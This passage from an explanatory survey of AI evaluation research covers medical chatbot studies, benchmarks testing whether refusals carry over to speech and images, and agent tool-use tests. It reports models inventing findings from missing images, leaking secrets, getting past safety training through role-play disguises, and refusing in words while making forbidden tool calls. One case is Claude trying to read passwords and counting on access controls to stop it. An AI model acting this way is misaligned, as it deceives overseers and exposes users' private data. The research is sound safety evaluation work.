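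The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A message with missing symptoms is a weaker input than the full scenario, as one ECG lead is weaker than twelve. Unlike an ECG program, though, a chatbot can ask for what is missing.

Two participants were given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. A doctor would have asked the other participant whether the headache had come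 on suddenly.

Accuracy fell further after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. As with the AI stethoscope in British general practice, accuracy alone did little good because of how people used the system.

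The participants were not ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully because they can feel them, or less clearly because they are frightened. Other tools may work better than a general chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care. That study looked at how patients' plans changed after they used the tool, whereas Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with what people would otherwise have used.

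### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Trials with more than a thousand people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and then answer the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than the real participants.

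The simulation was too optimistic, and it was also of little use for identifying which scenarios were hardest for people. For the level of care, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and even that small relationship was uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. Real participants behaved in many different ways. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One seems to have deliberately held back information to test the model, and another trusted the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

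The simulated patient probably also had too much medical knowledge. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases by itself, and telling it to act without medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge. Its knowledge may have affected which symptoms the patient mentioned and which suggestions it accepted.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

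### Typing errors, capital letters and dramatic wording

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to how patients' messages looked or sounded, while keeping the medical facts the same. The researchers used 61 cases of cancer patients with questions for their doctors and 147 health questions from Reddit. Their nine alterations included typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain wording and dramatic or "colorful" wording. They then asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med for advice.

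A model may give different advice when it receives the same message twice. The researchers therefore measured how much more often the advice changed when they altered the message than when they repeated the original. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for advice on whether to manage the problem at home.

| Alteration | Advice changed in either direction | Advice switched to managing at home | Switched to managing at home when doctors advised against it |
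|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases with a reliable answer from a doctor, so its figures can be higher than those in the column before it. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. In the paper, those figures cover changes in advice in either direction, and switches towards managing at home were less common.

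Extra spaces and lower-case letters leave every word in place, so an ideal model could ignore them. The additional mistakes they caused are mismatch loss. The effects of uncertain and dramatic wording are harder to interpret, because how patients describe a symptom can indicate how bad it is. The smaller Llama 3 model also wrote these versions and may occasionally have altered a fact, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

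Overall accuracy on these questions did not change, presumably because advice that became too cautious offset advice that became too relaxed. The two mistakes are not equally harmful, and a clinic that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that more patients who needed a doctor were being told to stay at home.

The alterations affected women more than men. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Under most alterations, they were also more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Removing words that revealed the patient's gender did not remove the disparity. The researchers asked each model to guess the gender from the remaining text, and the advice still differed between patients it guessed were men and those it guessed were women.

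The researchers used typing errors and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience with computers, but did not collect messages from such people. A real message might combine spelling mistakes with an unclear description of the symptoms, which would make it a harder test.

Gourabathina and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 exam-style cases. It fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the alteration and the format. The average loss was almost the same when a model received the complete case at once (7.5 points) as when it had to question a simulated patient (7.6 points), although they describe the problem as worse in conversation.

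MIT News reports that in follow-up work, the same changes to messages did not affect human clinicians' accuracy. Newer models can still be sensitive to tone. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. When the patient's account became emotional, GPT-5's score on the paper's main index fell by 39%, the largest drop of the four. All four were still equally good at recognising which problems were urgent.

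### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Many current models accept images as well as text, and researchers test them on medical questions that combine a short case description with a scan or photograph. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on such questions with and without the images. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the medical journal JAMA.

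Some of these correct answers are reasonable, since a good description of the symptoms can be enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 116 correctly with the images and 66 without them, while random guessing would get about 35.

Familiar answer options seem to explain the difference. The researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier for anyone who can see the image. GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% with images but fell to 20%, the same as guessing, without them. GPT-5 had probably learned which answers tend to go with which sets of options, or had been trained on online copies of some of the questions.

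If a model scores almost as well on a test without the images, its score does not show how well it reads images or how it would handle worse ones. Suppose a clinic tests GPT-5 on the JAMA questions but replaces the clear scans with phone photographs so dark that nothing is visible. GPT-5 should lose only about four points, unless the dark photographs mislead it. The clinic might conclude that GPT-5 copes well with poor photographs, although it would be answering without any useful image.

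The models may still use images to some extent. When Gu and colleagues changed the image in 40 questions so that a different option became correct, GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time. It had answered 83% of the original versions correctly.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without supplying an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add. Some newer versions described missing images more often than the versions they replaced.

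The invented findings were often serious. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from images that did not exist, its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photo of a mole fails to upload, a chatbot could therefore report skin cancer without mentioning that the photo was missing. The eye-screening system in Thailand frustrated nurses by rejecting a fifth of their images, but the nurses knew when it had given no result.

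Common scoring rules discourage that kind of caution because they count a refusal as a wrong answer, which rewards models for guessing. On Gu and colleagues' 175 questions, GPT-4o often refused to answer without the images. Refusing was the right response, but it lowered GPT-4o's score to 3.4%, the lowest of any model whose result they discuss.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small model that could not process images, using question-and-answer pairs from a large set of chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same set, it beat the leading image-reading models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists. Because the model could not see the X-rays, the test evidently measures something other than the ability to read them.

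One remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. When Asadi and colleagues did this for a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, only 240 remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Every model had answered the remaining questions wrong from the text alone, including any whose text points to a wrong answer, so the lower score probably understates how well GPT-5.1 uses images. The researchers recommend the method only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

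All of these tests concern accuracy. Whether a model's safety training also works on images is a separate question.

### ChatGPT Health and the format of the test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions from the public, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases in 16 versions each and asked ChatGPT Health to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours and going to the emergency department. Their log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini.

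The result that attracted most attention, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies, comes from 64 responses about only two conditions. It recommended too little care for a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In 128 other responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it recommended the emergency department every time. Across all six conditions, it recommended too little care in 17% of responses. The failures occurred when the patient was still fairly stable but likely to get worse.

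ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake. It sent 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor.

Details that should have been irrelevant sometimes changed the response. In one case, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions of the case that omitted laboratory results and vital signs, but in none of the 16 that included them. In another case about suicidal thoughts, the message appeared in all 16 versions with this data and only 7 of the 16 without it. A test using only one version of a case could therefore have found that this safeguard always worked or that it never did.

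OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in the real world. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The company also said that only a limited number of people could use it and that it would keep working on safety before a wider release. The researchers did tell ChatGPT Health to choose an option even if it would normally ask for more information.

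*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the same 60 cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cases used either the original wording or a patient's ordinary language, and the models either had to choose a letter or could answer freely. The emergencies in the table are the same asthma and diabetes cases.

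| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low | Correct answers, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's language | Letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

Most of the free-text answers were sensible, although they look dangerous in the table. In every answer scored as not urgent enough, the model had told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a certain symptom or test result appeared. The scale had no option for this advice, so the scorers recorded it as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who checked 23 of the models' answers considered 20 safe and disagreed with the original study about how urgent the asthma case was.

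OpenAI was therefore right that the format strongly affects the result, but everyday language and free answers did not improve the scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation "rescues" performance, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger test. There is also little sign of progress between models. With the original format, the six newer models were correct in 81.8% of cases, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same 60 cases.

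How a company sets up a product may matter more than which model it uses. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar evaluation on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, and found that its mistakes tended towards too much care.

### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

OpenAI's defence assumes the chatbot will ask the right questions and the patient will stay to answer them. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of the free-text answers included a question. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues looked more closely at how models respond to a patient's first message in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In July 2026, they sent four vague opening messages to models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

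One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient would reveal only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, a combination that can be fatal. All three models began with advice on treating an upset stomach at home, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. In 9 of the 12 conversations across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. They did better when the message was "chest hurt", which sounds alarming.

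The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, without mentioning any particular disease. With it, no model gave advice before asking questions in any of the 12 conversations. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the harness, the software and instructions around the model, and is easy to fix. But the models still did not always ask the question that mattered. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines. The researchers ran each conversation only once, and a script or another language model supplied the patient's lines, so the study does not show how real patients would respond.

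Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even with no safety stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. Patients who use a chatbot at home have no doctor watching to correct it.

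## Language models given speech and images

Many chatbots now accept speech and images, and some can also reply with pictures. Medical tests have shown that such models may describe images that nobody supplied, which is an accuracy problem. A company that has tested its chatbot's refusals on typed requests also needs to know whether it will refuse a harmful request that someone speaks, shows in an image or wants answered with a picture.

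### Why refusals might carry over

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers and does its calculations on those lists. To add speech or images, developers commonly attach an encoder, a network that turns sounds or pictures into lists of the same kind. They train the system so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the prevailing design. If a spoken request for help with a burglary produces nearly the same numbers as a typed one, a model that has learned to decline the typed request should also decline the spoken one.

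Safety training may not carry over to speech and images. Developers typically add the encoder to a language model that has already had its safety training, and in *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite research indicating that later training on images can erode or override it. The safety training is also mostly in text. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets that could make such models safer and found some with text alone and some that paired text with images, but none with speech. A spoken request might therefore resemble a typed one closely enough for the model to understand it, but not closely enough for the model to refuse it.

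Some products transcribe speech first and give the model only the text. The model should then refuse the same requests it refuses when they are typed, except where the transcript is wrong, but the transcript omits how the speaker sounded.

### Harmful requests spoken aloud

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests in writing and in computer-generated speech, in English and Chinese. The requests covered 20 types of harm, including violence, cybercrime and dangerous medical advice. One set of recordings was clean, and the other had varied accents, ages and emotions, sometimes with background noise or music. The table shows refusal rates in English.

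| Model | Typed | Spoken, clean | Spoken, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.3% |

The first three models refused about as often in speech as in text, and both Gemini models refused more often in speech. Results in Chinese were similar, except that Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate fell from 89.1% in text to 84.7% with the varied recordings. Gemini 3 Pro evidently interpreted the speech correctly, since it classified 97.8% of harmful requests in clean English speech as unsafe when the researchers asked.

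Disguising a request affected refusals much more than speaking it did. When the researchers hid the harmful aim behind role play or another cover story, Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate in English fell from 98.0% to 43.6% for typed requests and from 98.2% to 44.2% for spoken ones. Other models' refusal rates differed more between text and speech. Gemini 3 Flash refused only 17.4% of disguised requests in text but 47.7% in speech, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% in text and 63.3% in speech. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to give longer, more detailed answers in text and to refuse briefly more often in speech.

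The recordings were probably easier to understand than much real speech, because the researchers discarded any clip in which a speech-recognition program got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8% of those in Indian-accented English. As with ungradable eye photographs, the results don't show how the system handles the hardest inputs, because those were left out. The use of artificial voices may matter less, since average safety and privacy scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points when three adults re-recorded the scripts for some of the study's other tests.

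### Passwords and children's voices

Speech had a much larger effect on how the Gemini models handled private information. Wang and colleagues gave each model a secret, such as a password or card number, and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. They counted an answer as a leak if it restated the secret.

Gemini 3 Pro leaked by far the fewest secrets in text, 23.9%. In clean speech it leaked 77.7%, more than any other model except Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 68.5% to 89.8%. Gemini 3 Pro's text results would therefore have misled a company choosing a model for a voice product. The open-weight models leaked slightly less in speech than in text. Qwen3-Omni, for example, went from 72.6% to 69.5%.

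The increase may have occurred because the models learned to read numbers back, as people often do in conversation to confirm them. Mishearing cannot explain it, because a model has to hear a number correctly to repeat it. Reading a number aloud does little harm when the user is alone, but it could reveal a card number to everyone in a shared office.

Speech also contains information that a typed test leaves out. In another of the researchers' tests, a child's voice asks how to do something suitable only for adults, such as using a power drill. The words are harmless, but because the speaker sounds like a child, a safe answer would suggest getting help from an adult. The researchers reminded every model beforehand that the right answer might depend on who was speaking and how. They also asked each model separately whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult.

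| Model | Recognised the child's voice when asked | Took the child into account when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-Audio answered all of these requests as if an adult had asked. The scoring was strict, since a cautious answer counted only if it mentioned the child, but Qwen3-Omni also answered directly 98.2% of the time.

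When the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child, Gemini 3 Pro took this into account in 85.0% of its answers, up from 39.5% without the statement. The recording contained the clue, and the model could usually detect it and usually knew how to respond, so most of its failures were mismatch loss rather than information loss. Kimi-Audio had a different problem, because it recognised only 1.3% of the children's voices even when asked.

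### Harmless questions about harmless photographs

CSR-Bench pairs images with questions that contain nothing explicitly harmful on their own but are dangerous in combination. For example, a user might show a photograph of bleach and vinegar and ask whether to mix them. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each image and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. An answer counted as safe if it refused, warned the user or offered a safer alternative.

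Of the 13 models with results for both versions, 12 gave fewer safe answers when they were given the image. The average share of safe answers fell from about 58% with text to 51% with the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 63.2% to 54.9%, while the larger of two Qwen3-VL models barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.3%. The models already gave unsafe answers to about 42% of the text versions, so the image modestly worsened an existing weakness.

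The text version is also easier because it states what the image shows, so a model that reads "bleach and vinegar" doesn't have to identify two bottles. A lower score with the image could mean that the model failed to recognise the bottles, or that it recognised them but did not take the danger into account. Wang and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure by asking directly about the child's voice, but Liu and colleagues did not include a similar question about the images.

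How the researchers selected items may also have exaggerated the drop. More than half came from existing datasets, and the researchers kept those only if one model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, gave an unsafe or questionable answer to the version with the image. They did not filter the text versions this way. This selection should affect Qwen2.5-VL 7B most, but its score fell by 9.3 points, and the scores of two models that played no part in the selection fell further. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

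### Answers in pictures

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can produce both text and images. Three of its seven task types ask for text and four ask for an image. Three language models judged the results. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested, but the judges' average ratings closely matched those of human reviewers. The table shows how often the two commercial systems produced harmful output.

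| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a typed request in text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Answer the same request, shown as an image of the words | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Answer a question about a picture in text | 12.7% | 36.0% |
| Make a picture from a typed request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Make a picture and edit it over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

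Both systems produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text. GPT-5's average rate was 8.1% for text and 30.4% for pictures, while Gemini 2.5's was 33.0% for text and 48.3% for pictures. Showing the request as an image of the words did not make either system less safe.

Lee and colleagues wrote separate scenarios for text and pictures, so the averages do not compare the same request answered in two ways. The categories also differ. For example, only the text scenarios cover scams and cybersecurity. The average share of GPT-5's text rated harmful was 3.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 15.2% with GPT-5 Nano. The average for pictures was above 30% with both, so the gap between text and pictures does not depend on the choice of judge.

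The text and picture answers also went through different safeguards. When asked for text, GPT-5 usually wrote its own refusals. When it was asked for a picture, every refusal came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request and returned an error or nothing. For Gemini, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. If a product uses separate models in this way, a text evaluation doesn't test the model that makes the pictures.

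### How a misunderstanding can look safe

Lee and colleagues also tested Show-o, an openly available model. It gave harmful answers to 15.5% of the typed requests and to none of the same requests shown as images of text. Show-o probably could not read the words in the images and replied with something irrelevant. Its ratings indicate that it answered the image versions instead of refusing them, and none of the openly available models showed any sign of a working safety filter.

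This makes it hard to compare models by how often they give harmful answers. Suppose researchers speak 100 harmful requests to each of two models, and a model can give a harmful answer only if it understands the request.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful answers | 27 | 20 |
| Harmful answers as a share of all requests | 27% | 20% |
| Harmful answers as a share of understood requests | 30% | 50% |

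Model B looks safer if we count all the requests, but it gives a harmful answer to half of those it understands. If its developer improved only its speech recognition, so that it understood 90 requests, its harmful answers would rise from 20 to 45.

Something similar may have happened with Show-o2, the more capable successor to Show-o. The share of typed requests that led to harmful answers rose from 15.5% with Show-o to 54.1% with Show-o2. Lee and colleagues suspect that part of the increase came from Show-o2's different underlying language model. They also suspect that openly available models score relatively well on safety in the complicated picture tasks because they often fail to follow the instructions.

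Pan and colleagues therefore count only requests that the model understood. They first ask the model a harmless question about what it can see or hear. Five language models then compare its description with the original request, and people review the closest votes. This measures the effect of safety training more fairly, but it has drawbacks. Each model's score covers a different set of requests, so a model that understands only the simplest ones is scored only on those. Comparing models on requests that all of them understood would avoid this. A very cautious model might also refuse to describe harmful material and so appear not to have understood it, which would remove some of its refusals from the score.

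However, poor understanding makes a model look less safe when a test requires it to notice a danger. A model that fails to recognise bleach in a photograph will probably approve a mixture containing it, and one that can't tell a child's voice from an adult's will explain to a child how to use a drill. This could partly explain why scores fell with images in CSR-Bench, while refusals hardly changed with spoken requests in VoxSafeBench.

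### Requests split between text, sound and pictures

Omni-SafetyBench contains 972 harmful requests, each in 24 versions. Some versions use only text, sound, an image or a video. Others combine a typed instruction with a harmful phrase presented in a recording, an image or a video, or in both sound and pictures. The table covers six of the 11 models tested and shows how often each gave a harmful answer to a request it understood.

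| Model | One type of input | Text with sound or pictures | Text with sound and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

Most of the models were much less safe when the request combined several types of input. Wang and colleagues' spoken requests each stated the harmful aim in full. In Pan and colleagues' combined versions, a typed instruction refers to a phrase in the recording or picture, and the model has to connect the two. CSR-Bench requires a similar step. This difference may be the main reason Wang and colleagues found that refusals carried over well while the other two groups found a loss.

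A model's good score with one type of input did not reliably predict its safety with other inputs. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of harmful answers in the first column, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was much safer with combined inputs. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was about as safe as Gemini 2.5 Pro with one type of input, but more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer when text came with both sound and pictures. The retinal models likewise had similar scores until they were tested with a new camera.

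The averages also hide weaknesses in particular formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 5.9% of understood requests with one type of input, but to 50.8% when a typed instruction came with noisy speech.

### Whether safety training carries over

Pan and colleagues then gave MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the less safe models, extra safety training on pairs of better and worse answers. They compared a text-only dataset with one that paired text with images. The figures are again the share of understood requests that received harmful answers.

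| Extra safety training | Text | Text with an image of words | Text with speech | Text with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Text and images | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Safety training on text alone nearly halved the harmful answers to requests with speech. Training on text and images reduced them by about two-thirds, although neither dataset contained any sound. This is good evidence that safety training can carry over to other kinds of input through the model's shared internal representations. But the transfer was incomplete. After either kind of training, the model was still several times as likely to give a harmful answer when the request included speech as when it was only text.

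The researchers converted existing safety datasets into speech, images and combinations, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Each copy did only slightly better on its own format than copies trained on the original data, and the benefit was smallest for requests that combined text, an image and speech. Three methods that adjust the model's answers without retraining it worked less well than retraining. With each of them, more than a third of the requests with speech still led to harmful answers.

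A company can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate filter, such as OmniGuard, which checks text, images, video and audio. Zhu and colleagues trained it on more than 210,000 examples, each with an explanation by larger models of why it was safe or unsafe. OmniGuard labels an input as safe or unsafe, names the rule an unsafe input breaks and explains its decision. Zhu and colleagues report that the larger of its two versions outperformed strong competitors across 15 safety tests.

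Only two of those tests used audio alone, and for one of them the researchers converted written examples to speech by the same process they used for their training data. A good score on that test could partly reflect the filter's training on similar artificial voices, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform with real speakers and ordinary microphones.

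## Language models given tools, browsers and teammates

A language model with tools can carry out a harmful request itself, sometimes irreversibly. Developers call such a model an agent.

An agent works in a loop. The harness around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools with descriptions. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. The loop usually ends when the model replies with text alone. An evaluator has to check both the text and the tool calls, because the model may refuse in its final text after a tool call has already caused harm.

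### Refusing in words after acting

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each field had seven scenarios, each with a request for something forbidden, such as patients' private records. Two of the requests were direct, and five used known techniques for getting around safety training. One program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions, and another checked the final message for a refusal.

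They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the conversation. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. The last column of the table shows how often a model made a forbidden call during a run and then refused in its final message.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, prompt encouraging tools | Refused in words but made a forbidden call, safety prompt |
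|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

With the safety prompt, words and actions conflicted in this way in 219 runs, or about 5%. The problem was much worse for some combinations of model and prompt. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, it refused in words in 266 runs, but in 211 of those it also made a forbidden tool call. A company that monitored only the messages would have counted all 266 runs as safe. In other runs, GPT-5.2 replaced private details with "REDACTED" in its message but included the real details in its tool calls.

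Some of these cases are less serious than they look, because the model may have opened a record, recognised that it was private and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the call as a violation, because in a real system the query would already have gone through. That is clearly right for a payment, but more debatable for a query whose result nobody sees. They therefore separately counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then put private data in its final message. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 did this in 46% of runs, and in 21% it made a forbidden call and then refused in words.

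Claude's high scores are also hard to interpret. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, made a forbidden call in 20% and used tools only in permitted ways in about 6%. When they made at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so excluding runs without calls removes many of a cautious model's successes. To distinguish caution from inactivity, we also need to know how often a model uses tools for harmless requests.

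In a third of the runs, software blocked the forbidden calls. The models attempted them about as often as before, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs that exposed private data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to get round its rules, then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. The controls did stop it, but a system without them would have handed over the passwords and keys.

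Every run in this experiment included tools, so the results cannot show whether the models would have refused the same requests in an ordinary chat.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues made that comparison with five open-weight models. They wrote each harmful request in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a more insistent version of the tool request. Each model received 384 sets of three. The table compares the first two versions.

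| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe tool call | Made an unsafe tool call after refusing the chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289. Llama refused about as often in chat, so a company choosing between the two by refusal rate would have seen almost no difference, yet Llama made fewer than half as many unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat.

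Command R looks safest, partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The more insistent wording made Qwen and Mistral less safe but had little effect on the other models. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt helped every model. Among requests refused in chat, the instructions reduced Gemma's unsafe calls from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

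Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged each model's activations over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, then measured how far a new request's activations shifted in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. This refusal signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weak signal helped predict an unsafe tool call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

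Restoring the signal to its strength in chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, so the weaker signal does not fully explain them. In Gemma it eliminated 90%, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls that the five models still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further could prevent nearly all unsafe calls, but it also stopped most harmless tool use or made the output incoherent. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts more than which action it chooses. It could help a monitor identify risky requests, but it is a crude way to control the model.

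### Whether tools or wording made the difference

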